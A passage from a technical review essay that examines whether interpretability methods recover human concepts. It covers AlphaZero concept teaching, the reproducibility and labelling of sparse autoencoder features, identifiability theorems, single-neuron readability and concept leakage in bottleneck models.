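They then filtered the candidate concepts in two stages. First, they required that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose AlphaZero's move less than 20% of the time before seeing examples, and kept only the concepts that this version could then learn from them. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept a concept only if activity from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct v better than activity from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

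Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each worked on three or four concepts and saw 36 to 48 puzzles. They first solved some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
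| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after, where solving a puzzle meant choosing AlphaZero's move. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and their results don't support a stronger claim. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with eight gains and two losses averaging 0.85, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. If studying the solutions had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about one time in nine.

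It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may have primed them to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, examples of the concept worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have provided the same check, but recruiting one would be difficult because there are few world champions.

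In the puzzles for one concept, AlphaZero either provokes a small weakness near the enemy king and later gives up its queen for a lasting advantage, or prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four afterwards, and called one of the ideas "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept, but admit that what the examples have in common is not immediately clear. They suggest that a new concept may need a new word, because describing it in existing words will make it resemble existing concepts.

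This affects premise 3 in two ways. If the grandmasters did learn to recognise these positions, the distinction became a human concept before anyone had a word for it, so a recovered factor without a name may be one that people have not learned yet. But the researchers kept only concepts that another learner could pick up from examples, and discarded nearly all the candidates. The result therefore gives no reason to expect that people could learn a typical recovered factor.

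The method also has no identifiability guarantee. Many directions may satisfy the same inequalities, and sparsity selects one, much as it selected one set of axes for people's odd-one-out judgements. Even a grandmaster who solved every puzzle might be using a different rule that leads to the same moves.

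## Evidence from features in language models

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activity for directions that separated good lines of play from worse ones. Researchers who study language models often have no such criterion. Instead, they train a sparse autoencoder to describe all the activity at one point in a network as combinations of thousands of directions, then try to work out what each direction means.

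### From activity to labelled features

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a list of numbers, h. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 entries. Single entries often respond to things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than h has entries by giving each feature its own direction. This works as long as only a few features are active at once.

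A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. It computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where σ sets negative or small values to zero. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Some versions add a penalty on the sum of the entries, and TopK versions keep only the k largest. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction.

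Sparsity can favour blends of concepts. Suppose a third of the texts are only in French, a third are only about law, and a third are both. With one feature for French and one for law, the average text needs (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3 active features. If the autoencoder adds a third feature for French legal texts, every text needs only one. It would then have no feature that is active for all French texts.

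An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually get another language model to label them. It reads passages in which a feature was highly active and proposes a description, such as "adverbs that express frequency". To score the description, a language model then uses it to predict which new passages activate the feature, or to judge whether the words highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate it. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues point out that a high score shows only that the description predicts when the feature is active, and does not confirm what the feature does in the network.

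### Readable features from random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), tests whether good labels depend on the network having learned anything. They compared trained Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) to the same models before training, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. As a control, they fed the trained models new random numbers each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

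For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them and judge highlighted examples. Their main score is the probability that a correctly highlighted example ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. For the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

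A random network has learned no concepts, but the text it receives already has structure. If the input is x = Dc, where only a few entries of c are active at a time, multiplying it by a random matrix R gives Rx = (RD)c. The output is still a function of the same sparse c, so an autoencoder may be able to recover c from it. Heap and colleagues also consider that random networks might make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which explanation matters more.

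The label "lion" can therefore be accurate for a feature that responds only to the token "lion", whether or not the network has learned anything about lions. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in the trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The average label scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a feature can be readable simply because the text is written in words, though they do not conclude that features from trained models are meaningless.

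### Retraining on the same data

If an autoencoder finds the one true set of features, a second autoencoder with a different random start should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of a small Pythia model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the two autoencoders' features one-to-one to maximise average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

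Only 42% of the features were shared across autoencoders. In larger autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the features that did not recur had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature matched with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two features was only 0.10. Still, features that recurred in more runs had better labels on average.

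Even features counted as shared may differ considerably, because a cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between them. If a second run rotated two perpendicular directions by 45 degrees in their plane, each new direction would be an equal mix of the original two, yet both would still pass the threshold with a cosine of 0.71.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, again changing only the random start. They call a feature stable if a similar direction appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it appears in at most 5%. They also tried other types of autoencoder, with these results for similar numbers of active features:

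| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The type that reconstructed the activity best was the least reproducible. More training reduced the unstable share of TopK features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

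Unstable features responded more often to surface patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them worsened the reconstruction only slightly. But the directions that differed from run to run lay largely in the same lower-dimensional part of the space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with simulated data built from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

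For some features, an autoencoder may recover a block but not the axes inside it. On the structuralist reading, only the block would count as a result. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Labels could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Retraining can therefore reveal a difference between trained and random models that label scores do not show.

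The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. For one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the share of matching features was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. All three reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the reference. In another of their autoencoders, the closest counterpart to a feature for medical words was a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

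### When would the features be unique?

Two runs can produce different features because several sets are equally good, in which case the features are not identifiable. Or there may be one best set that training often fails to reach. Paulo and Belrose favour the second explanation because the training problem has many local optima. The simulated plane is an example of the first.

Ghosh and colleagues separate these possibilities by proving that autoencoders trained on a fixed fraction of the data and on all of it converge to the same features, up to order, as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that both autoencoders have the same objective, that the sample loss approaches the population loss, that training approaches an optimal solution, and that all optimal solutions have the same features. The last assumption is identifiability itself, so the theorem does not establish it.

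Some guarantees come from dictionary learning, the older field from which sparse autoencoders derive. One classical condition concerns the coherence μ, the largest cosine (ignoring sign) between any two directions in the dictionary. If a vector is a combination of k directions, no other combination of k or fewer gives the same vector as long as

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The autoencoders in the table above cannot meet this condition. Each has 16,384 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, and any dictionary of that size has a coherence of at least 0.035. The condition therefore allows at most 14 active features, but these autoencoders use 58 to 64. Their features may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

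Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) give another reason for doubt in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. Classical guarantees require nearly uncorrelated directions, but a language model may represent related concepts, such as truthfulness and harmlessness, in correlated directions. They also cite a proof that a standard encoder, which computes all the features in one simple step, cannot always find the best sparse combination, even when the right dictionary is recoverable.

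Newer results prove that some modified training methods recover features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, proves this for a method that adjusts the encoder so that groups of features are active with chosen frequencies. The proof assumes that the data come from a particular statistical model, which a language model's activity may not fit.

### Unique factors that match no concept

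Joshi and colleagues obtain uniqueness by changing the data. Their sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts, without labels for what changed between them. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three respects but describe the same shape and object. For each pair, the autoencoder takes the difference between the language model's activity for the two texts and describes it with as few changes as possible.

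Suppose that concepts c determine the activity h, and that V is the set of concepts that ever change within a pair. Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the changes in these concepts up to order and scale if four conditions hold:

1. The activity is a linear function of the concepts, h = Ac.
2. The concepts in V affect the activity in linearly independent directions, so there cannot be more of them than entries in h.
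3. The changes that occur span the whole space of changes in V.
4. For each concept in V, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, changes in all the others, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The autoencoder must also have one coordinate for each concept in V, and its limit on active coordinates must equal the true average number of changes.

The proof relies on the fact that mixing makes changes less sparse. Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in topic, and a third in both. The average number of changes per pair is then 4/3. If the autoencoder used the sum and the difference of sentiment and topic as its coordinates, both would change in almost every pair, so the average would be about 2, which exceeds the limit. The autoencoder also can't add a third feature for joint changes, like the one for French legal texts, because it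 has only two coordinates.

Now suppose that sentiment and topic always change together, so that condition 4 fails. If every change of a in sentiment comes with a change of ra in topic, the difference in activity is

a·A₁ + ra·A₂ = a(A₁ + rA₂),

where A₁ and A₂ are the directions for sentiment and topic. Only one thing varies in such data. An autoencoder with a single coordinate would recover the direction A₁ + rA₂, and the theorem, applied to this one factor, guarantees that it is unique up to scale. But it is neither sentiment nor topic. In a collection of restaurant complaints paired with enthusiastic film reviews, for example, it would be a shift from one kind of text to the other, for which people may have no word.

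If sentiment and topic both change in every pair, but by unrelated amounts, each pair needs two active coordinates whether it is described by sentiment and topic or by their sum and difference. Sparsity therefore cannot be used to choose between the two descriptions.

In both cases, how people choose the pairs determines whether the recovered factors are human concepts. Pairs that differ in ways people already distinguish will yield factors that match those distinctions, provided the other conditions hold.

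Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B using data whose relevant concepts they knew. The scores below are mean correlation coefficients. The linear probe is a simple classifier that, unlike the autoencoders, is trained on concept labels.

| What varied | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of single words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
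| Correlated concepts, single words | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large when concepts are correlated, a case that the theorem handles and ordinary autoencoders do not. On more realistic texts about truthfulness and refusal, the advantage is no larger than the variation between runs. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in such texts, so the researchers used as many coordinates as the activity has entries, knowingly violating one of the theorem's conditions. In a separate test, using more coordinates than there were varying concepts substantially lowered the correlation scores, which measure identifiability, but made the features better at changing the model's activity in the intended way.

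### One concept per feature, several effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied whether features isolate concepts that people chose beforehand. They generated about 382,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They then trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activity of two small language models.

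Most features were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier typically needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving. By the definition Marconato and colleagues use, the features were largely disentangled, but they did not match the concepts one-to-one.

The researchers also varied how often positive sentiment and the science domain occurred together. They report that the sparse shift autoencoder's correlation score held steady even when the two always coincided, "as its theory predicts". However, the theorem does not predict this in that case, because two values that always change together violate condition 4. Mueller and colleagues themselves note that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. The score can still hold steady, since a feature that blends two concepts can correlate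 fairly well with each.

They then tested what the features do. For each value of a concept, such as past tense or positive sentiment, they took the feature that correlated best with it, set that feature to five times its highest normal activity, and measured, near the model's output, the effect on every concept. Selectivity is the size of the intended effect divided by the sum of the effects on the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the autoencoder and the model, so on average the side effects together exceeded the intended effect.

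Each sum includes about eight side effects, so the result is less bad than it sounds. At a selectivity of 0.84, a typical side effect is about 15% as large as the intended effect, while at 0.25 it is about half as large. Some features had much higher selectivity than the average, up to 1.29.

Each feature affected several concepts by itself, although its activity had seemed to track only one. The side effects did not come from interference between features, since changing two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. A person who labels a feature "past tense" after reading the passages that activate it may therefore be right about when it is active but wrong about what turning it up will do.

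The sentences were simple and covered only four concepts, so the experiment cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use. The choice of feature may also affect the result. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output.

### Do single neurons have one main job?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons seemed unreadable. Several results from 2026 cast doubt on this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. If so, sparsity alone is no reason to prefer an autoencoder's directions to neurons.

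In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, a large open model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

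Cammarata also reinterpreted a famous neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Under this interpretation, the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. This can be tested on other pictures, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. These results support the new label better than its fit to cats and cars does, because any sufficiently general description could fit both.

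Other cases are less clear, such as a language neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata's explanation is that such neurons acquire new uses during training that are related to their earlier ones. The connection makes sense once explained, but people do not normally group the letters "iy" with home repairs. A neuron can therefore have one function, in the sense that its uses are related, without representing one human concept. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to mix meanings.

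The definition also affects how much progress there appears to have been since 2023, when Cammarata's project could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Sampling error is about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. *I Can See Everything*, a blog post that reviews the debate, adds that the 1.7% is not directly comparable with the 90% for Qwen3-32B. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary.

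In November 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This supports the same conclusion, but on its own it does not rule out a neuron contributing one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

Neurons have one advantage over the features of an autoencoder, which is that their axes are a property of the network and do not depend on an analyst's choice of penalty. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the axes would generally change what it computes. But a network with a different random start might have other axes, and studies comparing separately trained networks have produced conflicting results on this. Zhou and Klindt's theorem on single neurons requires at least as many dimensions as latent variables, and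 nobody knows whether language models meet that condition.

Even without a uniqueness theorem, a readable axis can support the modest claim that the network contains something that responds to a distinction people can name. This claim holds even if other sets of axes describe the network equally well. Researchers can test it on new examples and use interventions to test what the axis does.

Claims about what a network lacks need more evidence. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. Even if one autoencoder has no feature for deception, another run might have one, since about a third of the features they found appeared in only one of their nine runs. Listing neurons avoids this problem because a network has only one set of them. But accurate labels for individual neurons may not reveal what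 the neurons do together. Nanda points out that a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could together be part of a plan to take over the world.

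## Theorems that target concepts chosen in advance

In some research, people choose a few distinctions and supply data that reflect them. A theorem then guarantees that a learner can recover those distinctions, while the rest of the generating process stays unknown. Researchers who instead try to recover every factor behind a dataset, or every feature in a network, have no guarantee that people will recognise any of the results.

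### Concepts as directions

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, start from the usual equation x = f(z), where f can be any differentiable function that gives different observations for different z. They treat z as a way of arranging observations so that the concepts of interest become linear, not as the mechanism that produced the data. Their theorem therefore does not need premise 2.

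The simplest kind of concept, called an atom, is a direction a in the latent space. Its value for an observation is a·z, a weighted sum of the observation's latent coordinates z. A larger concept is a linear map made of several atoms. For example, "small dark red objects" combines an atom for size with one for redness. If the latent coordinates of a disc are its centre, radius and colour, the weights (1, 0, 0) give the centre and (1, −1, 0) give the left edge. Both are equally valid atoms under the definition.

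People indicate which atom they mean by filtering. They start with a base collection and select items whose value they judge to be close to some target b. Their judgement is noisy: they perceive a·z plus a Gaussian error with variance σ², which is independent of z. If p(z) describes the base collection, the filtered one follows

p_C(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(−(a·z − b)²/2σ²).

With σ = 1, people are 61% as likely to select an item one unit from the target as an item at the target, and 14% as likely to select one two units away.

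Filtering on one concept usually changes others. If the large dogs in a photo collection are mostly outdoors, selecting large dogs selects mostly outdoor scenes. But among dogs of the same size, the share of outdoor scenes does not change, because the selection depends only on size. Rajendran and colleagues rely on this, so they do not need independent concepts or interventions.

They call a set of atoms identifiable if every model that fits all the datasets assigns the same values to each observation, up to the order of the atoms and a change of scale and zero point. For n atoms in linearly independent directions, they prove that the base collection and n + 1 filtered datasets are typically enough, provided the filters vary sufficiently. For example, for any two atoms, at least one dataset must filter on the first but not the second. The learner has to know which dataset each item came from,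 but not which concepts people filtered on or their targets.

### Two concepts in a 100-dimensional space

Suppose a collection of photographs takes 100 latent coordinates to describe, and we care about only two atoms, the size s and the redness r of the main object. Four datasets are enough. One is the unfiltered collection, and the table shows the three filtered ones, with σ = 1. The last column compares how common a photograph is in the filtered dataset and in the unfiltered collection. A learner can estimate this by training a classifier to tell the two apart.

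| Filtered dataset | What people selected | Log of the ratio to the base collection, plus a constant |
|---|---|---|
| A | size near 1 | −(s − 1)²/2 |
| B | redness near 1 | −(r − 1)²/2 |
| C | size near 2 and redness near 3 | −(s − 2)²/2 − (r − 3)²/2 |

The other 98 coordinates do not appear in the last column, because they affect the filtered and unfiltered collections equally once size and redness are fixed.

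Dataset A reveals how far an object's size is from 1, but gives the same answer for sizes 0 and 2. To distinguish them, we can add the entries for A and B and subtract the entry for C. The squares cancel, which leaves

−s − 2r + constant.

This expression falls steadily as size or redness increases, so it helps distinguish values above the targets from values below them. This works only because dataset C has different targets. If people had again selected size near 1 and redness near 1, the size and redness terms would have cancelled, leaving a constant.

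The learner gets two numbers for each photograph and learns nothing about the other 98 dimensions. Rajendran and colleagues note that methods for recovering the whole latent space generally need at least as many datasets as the space has dimensions, which would be about 100 here.

Their experiments were much smaller, using synthetic data with two to four atoms in latent spaces of three to eight dimensions. The mean correlation coefficient between learned and true values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

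They also applied the idea to truthfulness in LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They assumed that the model represented truthfulness as a direction, and estimated that direction from pairs of true and false answers to the same questions. Shifting the model's activity in that direction, with adjustments for each question, raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 29.5%. An earlier method had reached 28.8% while changing the model's predictions less. The result suggests that the direction is useful, but the experiment does not test the theorem, because it assumes the linear representation and uses labelled pairs instead of filtered datasets.

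### Concepts in a trained network, without labels

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) ask when an analyst can recover concepts from a network that someone else has trained. Their example is an image classifier that misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, and the network had learned to rely on the darkness. An explanation that merged darkness and pumpkins into one concept would hide the mistake.

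If a network's internal activity e is an invertible linear function of the components z that generated the image, e = Dz, then the components can be recovered by finding a matrix M that undoes the mixing. PCA can find this matrix if the components are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie along perpendicular directions. ICA doesn't need the directions to be perpendicular, but under Comon's theorem the components must be statistically independent and at most one of them can be Gaussian.

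PCA and ICA can both fail when concepts are correlated. If darkness and the presence of a pumpkin have equal variance and tend to occur together, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, and PCA returns those instead of the two concepts. ICA looks for independent combinations, so it can't be expected to return two components that depend on each other.

Leemann and colleagues therefore use the pixels that each component affects. Their first condition is that small changes in different components alter separate sets of pixels, as a bird's head and legs might. An analyst can then look for directions in the network that respond to separate parts of the image. The coloured discs fail this condition, because moving a disc and enlarging it both change its rim. A weaker condition allows the effects to overlap if they are perpendicular, as in the orthogonality condition for mixing functions, and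 if their relative strengths vary between images. Without that variation, the choice of components could be arbitrary, like the choice between dividing a uniform sky into left and right halves or upper and lower ones. Either condition identifies the components up to order and scale, even if they are correlated, provided that the network also does not respond to image changes that the components could not have caused.

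On Shapes3D, they trained four kinds of variational autoencoder with each of three pairs of correlated factors. In 11 of the 12 cases, one of their two methods disentangled the factors better than PCA, ICA or the autoencoder's own coordinates. The largest gain was from 0.50 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, which still left the concepts partly mixed. When the factors were uncorrelated, ICA scored 0.65 on a classification network, compared with 0.37 for the separate-pixels method.

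They also extracted 30 directions from a network that classifies birds. Along one of them, the images ran from black birds to white ones. They named it by comparing the directions with attributes that people had already annotated, such as "primary color: white", and human meaning enters only at this step. The theorem is about generating components, so drawing conclusions about human concepts from it requires both premise 2 and premise 3. Rajendran and colleagues do not need premise 2.

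### Choosing classes or behaviours instead

Zheng and colleagues prove a theorem about data sorted into classes that requires neither linear concepts nor separate pixels. They first compare two classes at a time. Comparing sharks with turtles separates the sharks' concepts, "predator" and "sleek body", from the turtles' concept, "shell", but it doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body". Separating those two would require more classes, such as predators without sleek bodies.

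Full recovery requires, for each concept, a group of classes in which only one class has that concept and the others together cover all the remaining concepts. If every breed of dog barks and is furry, comparing breeds cannot separate barking from fur. Zheng and colleagues also assume that concepts are independent within a class. This may not hold for height and weight, since taller dogs of the same breed tend to be heavier.

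People contribute meaning by choosing the classes. If someone sorted the same animal photographs by the camera that took them, the class-dependent factors might be blur and a colour cast. If the conditions held, a learner could recover these just as reliably, but they would not be concepts about animals. In experiments with pictures of clothing, Zheng and colleagues varied the recovered coordinates and chose labels for the effects, such as "sleeve length". The labels look reasonable, but people who had not seen them might have chosen others.

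In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) sort examples by how a language model responds to them. They object that human-supervised methods favour simple concepts "that we know how to annotate". In their main example, a model reads short biographies and judges whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants the answer depends on gender. This gives four groups: people in high-income occupations, people in low-income occupations, men in occupations between the two, and women in those same occupations.

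The key assumption is that, for each concept, there is a pair of behaviours where changing that concept alone can turn one into the other, but changing any other single concept cannot. If the concepts also affect the log-odds of each behaviour linearly, the learner can recover the concepts up to order and scale, without labels for attributes such as gender or occupation.

To check the result, Goyal and colleagues simulated the behaviour from known genders and occupations, using the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B as input. Their method scored 0.86 for disentanglement, while the two sparse autoencoder features that best predicted the behaviour scored at most 0.49. Choosing the best feature for each known concept raised this to 0.76, but unlike their method, the sparse autoencoders were not trained on the behaviour.

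They then studied when the real model refuses requests, sorting prompts by whether refusal was likely, unlikely or in between. Harmful prompts, harmless prompts and prompts that only sound harmful separated neatly along two coordinates, which Goyal and colleagues interpreted as harmfulness and topic. There is no known right answer to check this interpretation against, and "alarming vocabulary" might describe the second coordinate equally well. Choosing refusal as the behaviour ensures that the concepts are relevant to it, but people still have to name them.

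### What the filter selects

The method of Rajendran and colleagues comes closest to establishing premise 3, because people express the concept through their own selections. They also do this when choosing text pairs for the sparse shift autoencoder. But their selections may not match the concept they had in mind.

Suppose annotators select photographs of large dogs but judge size by how much of the picture a dog fills. A dog's height in the picture is proportional to its real height divided by its distance from the camera, so

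log(height in picture) = log(real height) − log(distance) + constant.

If log height and log distance are latent coordinates, the right-hand side is an atom with weights 1 and −1. When all the theorem's conditions hold, as they can here, the learner recovers height in the picture up to scale and zero point. A dog that is twice as tall and twice as far away gets the same value. Someone who takes the coordinate to mean "size of dog" and uses it to order kennels will order some of the wrong size, and more photographs selected in the same way will not fix this.

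The defenders' best reply is that people can check for this. They can photograph a Great Dane from far away and see whether the coordinate still has a value that indicates a large dog. If it does not, they can ask annotators to judge size by the breed or nearby objects. This is much easier than checking whether an unlabelled factor is the right one, because they can compare the coordinate with the concept they intended. However, someone must first suspect that distance matters.

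### How position gets into a coordinate for shape

Even when all the labels are correct, a coordinate can contain information that does not belong to its concept. Researchers call this concept leakage and have mostly studied it in concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of labelled concepts from an input and then use those predictions to reach a decision.

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) demonstrated leakage with dSprites. They trained models with complete labels for shape, size and rotation, on images where the shape was always close to the centre. They then tested whether a linear classifier could use the learned coordinates to tell if a shape was near one corner of the image. None of the labels concerned position, so without leakage the classifier should have done no better than chance.

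Leakage was 80% for an ordinary bottleneck model and 98% for a variational autoencoder designed to keep the concepts apart, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is a perfect classifier. Leakage of 80% corresponds to 90% accuracy.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let x be the horizontal position, with 0.5 as the centre, and suppose that the coordinate for size is really

size + 3(x − 0.5).

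When every training image has x = 0.5, this equals the size exactly, so fitting the labels does not correct it. The error appears only when shapes move. Rajendran and colleagues' theorem would not rule out this error, because it relates learned values to true values only for the kinds of observation in the datasets.

More labels of the same kind do not reduce leakage. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained models to recognise only the handwritten digits 4 and 5, then used the two coordinates to classify the other digits as odd or even. Accuracy was 64%, which corresponds to leakage of about 28%. They argue that the better the coordinates capture the differences between 4s and 5s, the more they reveal about other digits.

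To reduce leakage, the full GlanceNet rejects unfamiliar inputs. It rejected about 85% of the other digits and almost all the off-centre shapes, which reduced leakage to about 2% for the digits and a negligible amount for the shapes. This is a sensible safeguard, but the researchers scored each rejection as a random guess, so the result does not mean that the coordinates themselves no longer contained information about position.

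Leakage also occurs on familiar inputs. A model might be 95% confident that a disc in the middle is large, but only 80% confident when the same disc is partly outside the picture. Both scores mean "large", but the difference between them gives information about the disc's position. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that a model can use such scores to perform a task even when the concepts are irrelevant to it, and that leakage grows as researchers add random concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to the scores being a projection of the data onto fewer dimensions, which preserves some of the data's structure.

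*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes between sufficient and minimal representations. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it contains all the information about it, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Training on labels rewards sufficiency but does not enforce minimality. Correcting a concept by hand can then make the model's decisions worse, because the correction also removes the extra information, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out.

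Marconato and colleagues later proved that a representation with concept alignment has no leakage. The proof requires that other factors don't affect the coordinates on the test inputs, and the dSprites models didn't meet this condition once the shapes moved.

### Is leakage always harmful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. No model can reliably recognise reptiles if its concepts include fur and stripes but not scales. A useful model therefore needs to get the missing information from the image. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the representation that people change when they correct a concept.

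To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong decisions made when all the labelled concepts have their correct values. The main comparison uses bird species and only 22 labelled concepts. One model can use only these concepts, while the other also has 500 unlabelled coordinates.

| | Concepts only | With 500 free coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
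| Accuracy of the concepts (area under the ROC curve) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The second model also responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five coordinates it weighted most heavily for each species were also in the first model's top five. Two concepts-only models with different random starts shared about as many. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is a strong case against removing all additional information from a model, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what a named coordinate means. Most of the extra information in this model is in separate, unnamed coordinates. The gain of almost 26 percentage points must come largely from information that the 22 concepts do not express. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that explanations based on an incomplete list of concepts are partial, but notes that this is also true of models without leakage. The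 paper sets aside the worry that leaked information may encourage shortcuts that fail in new conditions, treating it as a general problem of neural networks.

A low leakage score is not enough to show that a model uses its concepts properly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the final answer than the true concepts do. Of four designs, one had almost no leakage (0.002, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the others), but it predicts its answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

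### Disagreement, curved concepts and missing labels

Rajendran and colleagues' filter allows for annotators who make random errors, but not for annotators who follow different rules. Suppose half of them judge a dog by its real height and half by its height in the picture. The selected photographs are then a mixture of two groups. No single atom with Gaussian noise describes this selection, so the theorem does not apply to the pooled data.

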